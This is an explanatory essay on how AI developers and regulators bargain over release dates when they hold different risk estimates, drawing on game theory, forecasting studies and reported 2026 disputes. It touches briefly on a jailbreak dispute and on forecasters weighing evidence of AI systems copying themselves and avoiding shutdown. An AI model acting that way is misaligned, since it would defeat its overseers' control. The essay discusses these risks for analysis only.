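# Negotiating AI Agreements When the Parties Disagree About the Risk

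## The parties, the date and the disputed probability

Negotiations over artificial intelligence (AI) are often about timing. A company wants to release a model or start training a larger one, and a government, a competitor or a foreign state wants it to wait. The two sides can disagree widely about how likely the step is to cause serious harm. Bargaining theory, the part of economics and game theory that studies how parties share the gains from a deal, usually assumes that the parties agree about the odds. There is much less research on how disagreement about the odds affects the date, the terms and whether the parties reach a deal, and little of it is about AI.

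Suppose a developer has finished a system and a regulator can delay its release. The developer puts the chance of serious harm from releasing it today at 2%, and the regulator puts it at 20%. The developer's safety staff keep finding and fixing faults, and both parties accept that this work lowers the risk every month. The regulator therefore does not want to block the system permanently, and the developer could accept a short delay, so they bargain over the release date. The release is the *step* in dispute, and 2% and 20% are the parties' *risk estimates*. Each party's *preferred date* is the one it would choose if it alone decided, and the regulator's is later. The *agreed date* is the one they settle on.

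How fast safety work lowers the risk is also uncertain, and that can matter a great deal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a modelling paper about regulators who pace AI, concludes that in a scenario with both a risk ceiling and a deadline, no rule lets a regulator promise to meet both if safety work might be only half as productive as the model's fitted value. The imaginary developer and regulator expect the same rate of improvement, so their dispute is about the starting probability.

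### Who bargains, and what they trade

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model because of security concerns, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI planned to give the model to a small group of partners first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. The terms therefore covered who could use the model as well as when. An executive order had already asked certain developers to submit new models for review voluntarily.

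Developers also bargain with each other, or would like to. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced that his company had decided on its own to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports his argument that six weeks is "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of their own, and the company's researchers want the whole industry to agree on common safety rules, since otherwise careful companies will lose to reckless ones, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Competitors who simply agree to slow down together may be forming a cartel, so a deal between developers may need government support.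 OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful.

States also bargain over access to AI models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that Washington asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and then withdrew the request.

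Setting a date also requires deciding what the waiting period blocks and when its clock starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed number of days, perhaps ten at first and ninety later. Training could continue in the meantime. Amodei's version is narrower. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable successors, and that Amodei suggests a law begin with 60 to 90 days.

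The same bargain can cover testing and outside monitoring. Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". The money at stake includes penalties for breaking the terms and the revenue a developer gives up by waiting. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". A developer might accept a longer wait in return for protection from lawsuits, but Amodei's proposal rules out that trade, since a company that had followed every rule would still be liable for the damage it caused.

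### What each party brings to the table

The developer's 2% is a *subjective probability*, a degree of confidence rather than a rate measured over repeated releases of the system. Such numbers are common in public debate about AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes apparently precise claims of catastrophe and favors examining the particular pathways by which harm could happen. That is reasonable advice for a negotiator too. But a regulator who accepts March and refuses February has weighed the danger somehow, and stating that judgement as a probability at least lets the other side argue with it.

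A party's *prior* is the probability it holds before it sees some piece of evidence, and its *posterior* is the probability it holds afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if the step is harmful ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

The developer's 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and the regulator's 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose an outside team tests the system and finds nothing wrong, and both sides think this result is four times as likely from a harmless system as from a harmful one. The developer's odds fall to 1 to 196, about 0.5%, and the regulator's fall to 1 to 16, about 6%. Although both sides interpret the test the same way, the regulator's odds are still a little over twelve times the developer's.

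Depending on what the parties want, they may agree on what to do even though their probabilities still differ. *Expected utility* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes to a party, each weighted by the probability that the party gives it. Suppose release brings each side a benefit worth 10 units, and the harm, if it happens, is a loss of 100 units to each. Before the test, release today is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to the developer and 10 − 20 = −10 to the regulator. After the clean test, the regulator's figure is about 10 − 6 = 4, so it now prefers release today to no release, although it still thinks the developer greatly underestimates the risk. It may prefer release next month to either.

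The *default outcome* is what happens if the talks fail. Bargaining theorists call it the "disagreement point", which is confusing when the parties also disagree about the facts. If the law lets the developer release without permission, the default is release today, and the regulator has to offer something in exchange for a delay. If the developer needs a licence, the default is no release, and the developer has to offer something in exchange for the licence.

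The *zone of agreement* contains every set of terms that both parties prefer, by their own estimates, to the default outcome. If the developer would wait up to six months to avoid a breakdown, and the regulator would accept any wait of at least four months, the zone runs from four to six months. If the regulator insists on at least eight months, there is no zone. A *side payment*, meaning money or another transferable benefit, might create one. For example, a large enough government contract could make the developer willing to wait eight months.

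### Choosing one deal out of many

A zone of agreement does not determine which deal the parties will strike. Economists usually answer that question with the *Nash solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the set of terms that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the default outcome.

For example, two parties might be able to share $100 million if they agree on a split, and get nothing if they don't. An even split maximizes the product of their gains, at 50 × 50 = 2,500, while a 70–30 split gives only 2,100. If one party has a fallback worth $20 million, an even split gains it only 30 and the other party 50, for a product of 1,500. The maximum is now 1,600, which they reach when the party with the fallback gets $60 million and the other gets $40 million, so that each gains 40. The fallback therefore increases its owner's share by $10 million, even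 though it is never used.

Attitudes to risk also change the answer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a risk-neutral party dividing a pie with a risk-averse one, whose utility is the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the risk-neutral party two thirds. The alternative Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which equalises the parties' utility gains as fractions of the maximum each could get, gives it about 62%.

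One reason to take the Nash solution seriously as a prediction is that a simple haggling game also leads to it. The parties take turns proposing a split, and each refusal reduces the value left to divide. If a refusal destroys half the remaining value, the first proposer gets two thirds, but if it destroys only 1%, the first proposer gets 50.25%, close to the even split under Nash's rule.

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, criticises the rule using the case of an arbitrator with one indivisible item that two people want equally. The Nash solution recommends a coin flip and treats it as strictly better than giving the item to either person. An expected-utility maximiser can't rank the flip above both outcomes, because its value is the average of theirs. Real arbitrators don't seem to rank it that way either, since Peitler cites the American Arbitration Association's claim to decide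 clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. The objection is weaker for a release date, which can be adjusted about as finely as money, than for a step that a developer either takes or doesn't. Also, when the parties' risk estimates differ, each party's gain in the Nash product is calculated from its own estimate, so the product combines two incompatible views of the world.

### What a gap between estimates can hide

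A regulator may want a later date than the developer for several reasons, which can be hard to tell apart in a meeting. It may think harm is more likely, know something the developer doesn't, care more about the harm, define "harm" differently, or be bluffing.

Real differences over probability do seem to drive much of the AI debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk into conclusions and premises, and then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the others were resolved) concerned what causes what, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% current facts, 11.1% values and about 4% definitions. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI can't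 be controlled in the long run, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not negotiators with money at stake, and a language model did the sorting, though human reviewers checked a sample of the extracted arguments and found little to object to. LeCun calls the takeover risk overblown, whereas Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, gives the median view among surveyed AI researchers as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

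In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. Part of the trouble was a lack of information. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had to work out for itself that the concern was probably a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Sharing evidence might not have been enough to settle the dispute, because the two sides appear to have looked at much the same flaw and reached different risk estimates. Anthropic reviewed the technique and judged that it exposed only minor vulnerabilities that were already public, according to a summary by ypyl, *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).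 Officials had telephoned Amodei and concluded that he did not take the problem seriously enough, thezvi writes in *AI #173*, while Amodei tried to explain why he saw no need for a shutdown.

The stakes are how bad the harm would be, and for whom. Koçak and colleagues also pair Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who agrees with him that AI will eliminate jobs. The two differ partly over whether the gains will spread, which is a question of cause and effect, and partly over whether a transition that is good on average is acceptable given what it does to the losers. Stakes can also be simply commercial. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the case for a slowdown, and UA.News points out that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips.

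Stakes are easy to confuse with probabilities because expected loss is the product of the two. A 20% chance of losing 100 units is as bad, in expectation, as a 2% chance of losing 1,000, so a regulator with either belief might ask for the same date. An offer of liability would distinguish the two regulators. Suppose the developer, who puts the probability at 2%, promises to pay 100 units if the harm occurs. The developer expects to pay 2. A regulator who puts the probability at 20% expects to collect 20, while one who agrees with the developer's 2% but considers the harm ten times as bad expects to collect 2.

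Parties can give different probabilities without disagreeing, because they may be defining the risk differently. The developer's 2% might be the chance of mass casualties, and the regulator's 20% the chance that criminals use the system in any serious cyberattack; both could be right. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that, after the Fable 5 dispute ended, Anthropic said the industry needed "a consistent way to assess and fix" jailbreaks. Measurements can be inconsistent too. OpenAI wants to track how intelligent models are by their perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. Two developers could therefore sign the same perplexity limit and mean different things by it.

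Finally, a party may not believe the estimate it states. The regulator gains by saying 30% if that leads to a later date, and the developer gains by saying 0.5% if that leads to an earlier one. Koçak and colleagues say they analyse only expressed reasoning, which may differ from what a speaker privately thinks. Amodei has faced this suspicion for some time. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of stoking fear to get rules that protect it from competitors. When Amodei called in June 2026 for government powers to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted more such accusations. These accusations don't show what he believes. An action that gives up something valuable is better evidence than a speech, and Anthropic's six-week delay seems to give up a lot in a race where the leaders are a few months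 apart. But the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so it is hard to say how much the delay cost its owners.

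## Whether well-informed parties can keep different risk estimates

Suppose the developer and the regulator define the harm in the same way, care about it equally, aren't bluffing, and have told each other their estimates, yet the developer still puts the risk at 2% and the regulator at 20%. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people can't keep disagreeing like this if they meet certain conditions, the most controversial of which is that they started from the same prior. If the parties did start from the same prior, a lasting gap means that they haven't finished learning from each other, and more talk should close it. Otherwise, they may have to strike a deal while they still disagree.

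### Aumann's theorem

Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, review the model of knowledge behind the theorem. The model has a finite list of possible states of the world, only one of which is real. Each party's information divides this list into cells, and the division is called the party's *partition*. The party can tell which cell contains the real state but can't tell the states inside that cell apart. It knows a fact if the fact holds in every state in that cell. A fact is *common knowledge* if both parties know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

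Both parties begin with the same probabilities for the states (a *common prior*), and each conditions on its own cell to get a posterior for a given event. Aumann's theorem is that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they are equal, provided the prior gives this situation a probability above zero. Neither party needs to know what evidence the other has.

The "common knowledge" condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose there are twelve equally likely cases, and release would cause harm only in cases 4 and 5. The developer's tests tell it whether the real case is in 1–4, 5–8 or 9–12. The regulator's tests tell it whether the case is in 1–5, 6–10 or 11–12. Each side knows how the other's tests work but doesn't see the result. The real case is 1, so the developer knows it is in 1–4 and puts the risk at one in four, or 25%. The regulator knows it is in 1–5 and puts the risk at two in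 five, or 40%.

Each side can already work out the other's estimate. The developer's four cases all lie in the regulator's first cell, so the regulator's estimate must be 40%. The developer's estimate would be 25% in any of the regulator's five cases, because the developer's other cell, 5–8, also has one harmful case in four. But the regulator can't rule out case 5, and in case 5 the developer couldn't rule out cases 6, 7 and 8, where the regulator's estimate would be zero. So the regulator doesn't know that the developer knows the regulator's estimate. That gap in the regulator's knowledge is enough to let two perfectly rational parties with the same prior keep estimates of 25% and 40%.

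If they announce their estimates in turn, the hole closes:

| Announcement | Cases nobody has publicly ruled out | Developer's estimate | Regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1–12 | 25% | 40% |
| Developer: 25% | 1–8 | 25% | 40% |
| Regulator: 40% | 1–5 | 25% | 40% |
| Developer: 25% again | 1–4 | 25% | 25% |

Both sides already knew the numbers in the first two announcements, but announcing them makes them public. If the true case were 5, the developer would realise this after hearing the regulator's 40%, because only case 5 would fit both sides' test results, and it would raise its estimate to 100%. The developer instead repeats 25%, so the regulator learns that the case isn't 5 and lowers its own estimate to 25%.

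The general proof uses a set of states that, once the estimates are common knowledge, consists of whole cells of both the developer's partition and the regulator's. In the example, this set is cases 1–4. If the developer's posterior is the same in each of its cells within the set, then the probability of harm over the whole set equals that posterior, because it is an average of the posteriors in those cells. The same reasoning applies to the regulator. A common prior gives the set only one probability of harm, so the two posteriors must be equal. This last step fails when the parties have different priors, because the set can have a 2% chance of harm under one prior and a 20% chance under the other, and both parties can know this.

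### How long the conversation takes

Honest parties with a common prior can nearly agree after a limited number of announcements, even in a real dispute, which has far more than twelve cases. Aaronson first conjectured that agreement would take too long, but refuted this in *The Complexity of Agreement*. The paper shows that two parties need at most 1/(δε²) announcements, however much each of them knows, before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. They need at most 64 to get within 25 percentage points with a probability of three quarters, and at most 4,000 to get within 5 points with a probability of 90%. Making 4,000 announcements would take people many meetings, but it is a small exchange for two computers.

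The bound comes from tracking the average squared estimate over everything the prior allows. As long as the parties are likely to be more than ε apart, each announcement raises that average by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't pass 1, which limits the number of announcements. The parties can also just say "high", "low" or "medium", though the bound is then a few thousand times larger. The calculations are harder than the communication. The running time of Aaronson's procedure for parties with limited computing power grows exponentially as ε shrinks, and he concedes that the procedure isn't practical.

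Aaronson's argument also implies that a conversation between such parties would be strange. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't expect him to raise his estimate by only 10 points. By the same reasoning, a regulator who has just said 20% should expect the developer's next figure to average 20%. No one negotiates with that expectation. Since conversation length is only a small obstacle to agreement, Aaronson concludes that the explanation for lasting disagreement must lie in where priors come from.

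*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) drops the assumption that the parties share a common prior. It models a person and an AI system that have to reach similar estimates about a task, but the mathematics applies to any two parties. For one question, two parties need at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. For M questions and N parties, the bound is on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). The new term D can be enormous, since a dispute that depends on thirty yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ states, just over a billion.

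Nayebi's result relies on a lemma that the parties can find a common prior with high probability, however far apart they begin, so it doesn't prove that parties with different priors will agree if they talk for long enough. Two parties with no private information, one at 2% and the other at 20%, have no evidence to share, and neither has a reason under Bayes' rule to change its estimate. The bound therefore seems most useful as a measure of what it takes to build a shared prior among parties who are willing to adopt one, which excludes a regulator that thinks its own prior is right.

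### Why private information gives no reason to bet

In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the *no-trade theorem*, which gives conditions under which new private information can't create a bet that both sides expect to win, even though such a bet seems possible whenever two people disagree about a probability. Suppose that traders share a prior, that none of them enjoys risk for its own sake, and that they have already made every trade that benefited them all. Each then learns something privately. If it is common knowledge that everyone would accept some further trade, then no one strictly gains from it, and traders who dislike risk won't make it at all.

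The twelve cases show why. Each side's willingness to trade gives the other evidence about the risk. Suppose a ticket that pays $100 if release causes harm is on offer at $33. The regulator estimates the risk at 40%, so it values the ticket at $40 and wants to buy. The developer, at 25%, values it at $25 and wants to sell. But the regulator would bid only if the case were in 1–5, so a developer in case 5 would learn from the bid that harm was certain, and would refuse to sell. If the developer agrees to sell, the regulator can infer that the case isn't 5. The ticket is then worth $25 to the regulator, which no longer wants it at $33.

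Milgrom and Stokey's result requires slightly less than a common prior. The parties may start with different probabilities of harm, as long as they have already made the bets that this difference makes attractive and they agree on what any new information means. A developer might pay more than the expected loss to insure against a risk, so buying insurance doesn't imply different priors. But if a rational developer and a rational regulator both know they would take opposite sides of a purely speculative bet, their priors differ. Contracts that depend on later evidence can make use of this difference, so whether the parties share a prior matters for the terms of a deal as well as for the argument before it.

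### Whether rational people must share a prior

The argument for a common prior is roughly that a rational person's probabilities depend only on that person's information. If two rational people had no information, nothing could make their probabilities differ, so they have the same prior, and any difference between them today comes from what they have learned since. John Harsanyi built this idea into game theory in 1967–68, when he modelled players who are unsure about one another as if a single lottery, with odds known to everyone, had dealt out their private information. Aumann relied on the common prior assumption in 1976 and defended it at length in 1987. Bonanno's textbook (2015) also calls it "like-mindedness".

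The first premise goes beyond what the usual theory of subjective probability requires. Leonard Savage's 1954 version derives a person's probabilities from their choices. If the choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person acts as though every event had a definite probability. The conditions don't determine what that probability is, so someone who puts the harm at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% can both satisfy them. In a 1995 review of the assumption, Stephen Morris argued that economists accept that rational people have different tastes, and since Savage's theory treats tastes and probabilities alike, it is odd to let only tastes vary. A defender can answer that probabilities, unlike tastes, are supposed to track something outside the person. That seems right, but it would be more persuasive if anyone had a rule for finding the correct prior when a new kind of system is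 first released.

Faruk Gul challenged the second premise in 1998. On Savage's account, a probability summarises a person's choices, and nobody has ever made a choice before having any information. The developer and the regulator were never in that state, so a claim about their probabilities in it has no obvious meaning. They do have present beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs, but a common prior restricts these strongly and needs its own defence. Around the same time, several theorists provided a partial answer by showing that, in finite models, the parties' present beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly when there is no bet that both commonly know to be favourable to themselves. This gives the assumption a meaning that one could check today, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

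Another defence concerns where the priors came from. If two people's priors differ because of their careers or teachers, then they had the same prior before that influence and have simply had different experiences since. Aaronson relays Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson's argument, which traces the difference back until the only possible cause left is something like DNA. On this argument, the regulator should have little confidence in its 20% estimate if it would have said 2% with different genes, since either party could have been born with the other's prior.

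Hanson made the argument precise in a 2006 paper on "uncommon priors". In his model, each person has beliefs about how everyone got their priors, and each person's own prior must be consistent with those beliefs. People who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must then have the same priors. To keep a different prior, a person has to believe that the process that produced their own was linked to the truth in a way that the process behind other people's was not.

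Negotiators often say things like this. The regulator may think that AI companies hire optimists, and the developer may think that officials get blamed for disasters but never for the benefits lost when they delay a product. Both suspicions could be correct, in which case each party has a reason to discount its own estimate as well as the other's. But Hanson's requirement is an extra condition on rationality, and a follower of Savage can reject it. Everyone has to reason from some prior, and the fact that a party came to its prior by accident doesn't by itself show which prior would be better.

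Morris also considers the practical defence that models with different priors can account for any behaviour and so have no explanatory value. A modeller can avoid this problem by specifying where and by how much the priors differ, which is easy when the parties have stated their estimates publicly.

A party that accepts none of the arguments for a common prior can still learn from being outnumbered. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* examines groups in which any member can act alone, so the most optimistic member tends to decide for everyone. The article calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that it is hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. It also notes that sufficiently rational agents can correct for the problem without communicating, just as a careful bidder at an auction allows for the winner usually being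 the one who overestimated most. A developer that learns it is the only one willing to release could lower its confidence for that reason alone.

### When both sides see the same evidence

The standard result is that priors hardly matter in the long run if the parties share enough evidence and know how to interpret it. If they know how often a harmful system would pass a test and how often a harmless one would, and the two rates differ, then an endless series of tests will lead both parties to the truth, and so to the same risk estimate.

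Now suppose they disagree about the tests. Both start by putting the risk at 10%, and both think a harmless system always passes. The developer thinks a harmful system has a 25% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer is right and a 50% chance that the tests can't detect this kind of fault, in which case a harmful system always passes. The system passes five tests in a row. The developer's estimate falls to about 0.01%. The regulator's falls to about 5.3% and stays there however many more tests the system passes, because further passes can't distinguish a harmless system from a harmful one that the tests can't detect. The regulator's estimate is now almost 500 times the developer's, even though they started with the same estimate and saw the same results.

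Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz worked out the general case in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). Two people watch the same endless sequence of signals, and each is unsure how informative the signals are. In the long run they learn how often each signal appears, but that frequency may fit either answer, given a suitable view of the signals. What they end up believing is then

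long-run odds of harm = prior odds × (how likely the party thought that frequency was if the step is harmful ÷ how likely it thought it was if not)

If the two people fill in the brackets differently, they still disagree after infinitely many observations. Even a very small doubt about the signals can leave a large disagreement if each person's probabilities fall off slowly for test qualities far from the expected one. This is the fragility the title refers to. If the probabilities fall off very fast, a small doubt leaves only a small disagreement.

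This example doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because the developer and the regulator shared a prior about the harm but had different priors about the tests. The example suggests that more runs of the same test won't help them negotiate. Running the test on a system in which they planted a fault themselves might help, because it would show whether the test can catch such a fault.

### What happened when forecasters argued about AI risk

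Real estimates of AI risk differ far more than those of the imaginary developer and regulator. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called p(doom). They range from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Roman Yampolskiy and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a mean extinction risk of 14.4% within 100 years, with individual answers from effectively zero to near certainty. It also warns that many experts name no timeframe and that "doom" may mean extinction or a permanent loss of power, so some of the spread comes from differences in wording.

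*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises the best test so far of whether argument closes such a gap. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction, and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

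Over the discussion, the sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The gap of about 25 percentage points therefore narrowed by about five, nearly all of it on the concerned side. In terms of odds, the concerned group's figure fell from roughly 330 times the sceptics' to roughly 210 times. The arguments may have had less effect than these changes suggest, since many participants attributed their changes to something else. The organisers had also picked people for their strong views, and people who start at an extreme often drift back a little anyway.

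Parties who shared a prior and announced their estimates honestly, as Aumann assumed, would have ended much closer together, so at least one of his assumptions failed. The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against the two obvious explanations, laziness and misunderstanding, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A difference in priors fits what the participants said. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrives. Each group interpreted the evidence from its own starting point, which it had not got from a fact that the other group lacked.

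But the experiment can't separate different priors from poor reasoning, or from a belief that the other side reasons poorly. The institute itself raises the possibility of motivated thinking. One finding is especially hard to explain by different priors alone. For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds. The participants apparently did treat other people's opinions as evidence, as Aumann's parties would, but they gave much more weight to some people than to others.

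Participants also looked for *cruxes*, the questions due to be answered by 2030 that would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Yet one of the top cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The two groups also had mostly different cruxes. Alignment research would change the concerned participants' estimates, while new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power would change the sceptics'.

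The two groups were closer on questions where one might have expected them to disagree. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450.

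Past accuracy doesn't yet favour either superforecasters or specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament with 169 people in 2022, and 38 of its short-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. Neither a regulator who doubts the superforecasters' low risk estimates nor a developer who doubts the specialists' high ones can therefore dismiss them by pointing to a worse record.

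This stubbornness also appears outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had worked with their scientific opponents reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". These are people's own accounts of themselves and their opponents, so they probably overstate how much beliefs changed.

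### Whether the missing ingredient is information

A common-prior theorist can reply that the sceptics just don't know the literature. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers some support for this. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They fell into two clusters. One sees AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Still, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

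Field also asked how familiar respondents were with technical terms, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism stems from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. The correlation is only −0.23, and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

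His survey included a small experiment on the same question. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random: a summary of the worry by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the forecasting project read for 80 hours and hardly changed their estimates either, although most of them weren't AI specialists. Unfamiliarity may explain why some busy engineers have low estimates, but it doesn't explain the sceptics' low estimates well.

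The two sides also seem to agree on many facts. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, current facts made up 38.6% of the premises in arguments about existential risk, about twice their share of the root disagreements. LeCun, for instance, argues from the history of technology, in which countermeasures have followed each new danger. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an extinction. Someone can accept all of LeCun's history and still think it is irrelevant to this case, much as the regulator accepted that the system had passed five tests. Koçak and colleagues are hopeful that forecasts will converge as evidence accumulates and that research can narrow disputes about causes. Given the fragility result, that hope depends on the parties agreeing beforehand on what the evidence would mean.

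### Whether time does better than argument

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts across all questions. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if the experts came to share a single view.

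The panel tracks people's forecasts over time without anyone trying to persuade them. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, members forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap between the two groups shrank by a little over half in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so the gap between the public and the experts grew.

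That is the most encouraging evidence for convergence, but it has limits. The question was about impact, not harm. The averages also hide much individual stubbornness or noise. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The public lived through the same nine months of AI news as everyone else, which suggests that an event closes a gap only between people who notice it and interpret it similarly.

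How much people disagree about the risk of harm depends heavily on which harm they are asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were more worried than experts about this harm, although they had made up most of the sceptics in the 2023 project.

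The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert put the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 5% and 10% if it is rapid. These medians don't show how much the experts disagreed within each scenario, but they do imply that a dispute that appears to be about danger can stem largely from different expectations about the pace of progress. A developer who is sure that progress will be slow could put the risk by 2100 at 2%, and a regulator who is sure that it will be rapid could put it at 10%, while both accept all of the panel's conditional forecasts.

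## How risk estimates change the agreed date

If the developer still estimates the risk at 2% and the regulator at 20% after discussing it, they can nevertheless bargain over the date. A small model shows how they can agree on one date despite their different estimates. The model is an original illustration, not a published result, though it uses standard elements (discounting, a risk that falls over time and the Nash bargaining solution). Its numbers don't describe any real system.

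### What each party would choose alone

Suppose release brings a benefit B and may cause a loss L, both the same for the two parties. Each party discounts the future at a yearly rate r, so it values a benefit next year a little less than the same benefit today. Safety work lowers the risk at a yearly rate s. A party whose estimate for release today is p then values release after t years at

value = e^(−rt) × [B − pL × e^(−st)]

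The bracketed term is the benefit minus the expected loss on the day of release, and the factor in front discounts it to today.

To find the preferred date, compare the cost and the benefit of waiting slightly longer. Waiting costs the party r times the whole bracket per year, and it saves s times the expected loss. Early on, a worried party saves more than it loses, so it waits. The two amounts become equal when the expected loss has fallen to rB/(r + s), which happens at

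preferred date = ln[(r + s)pL / (rB)] / s

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives a negative number, the party wants to release today.

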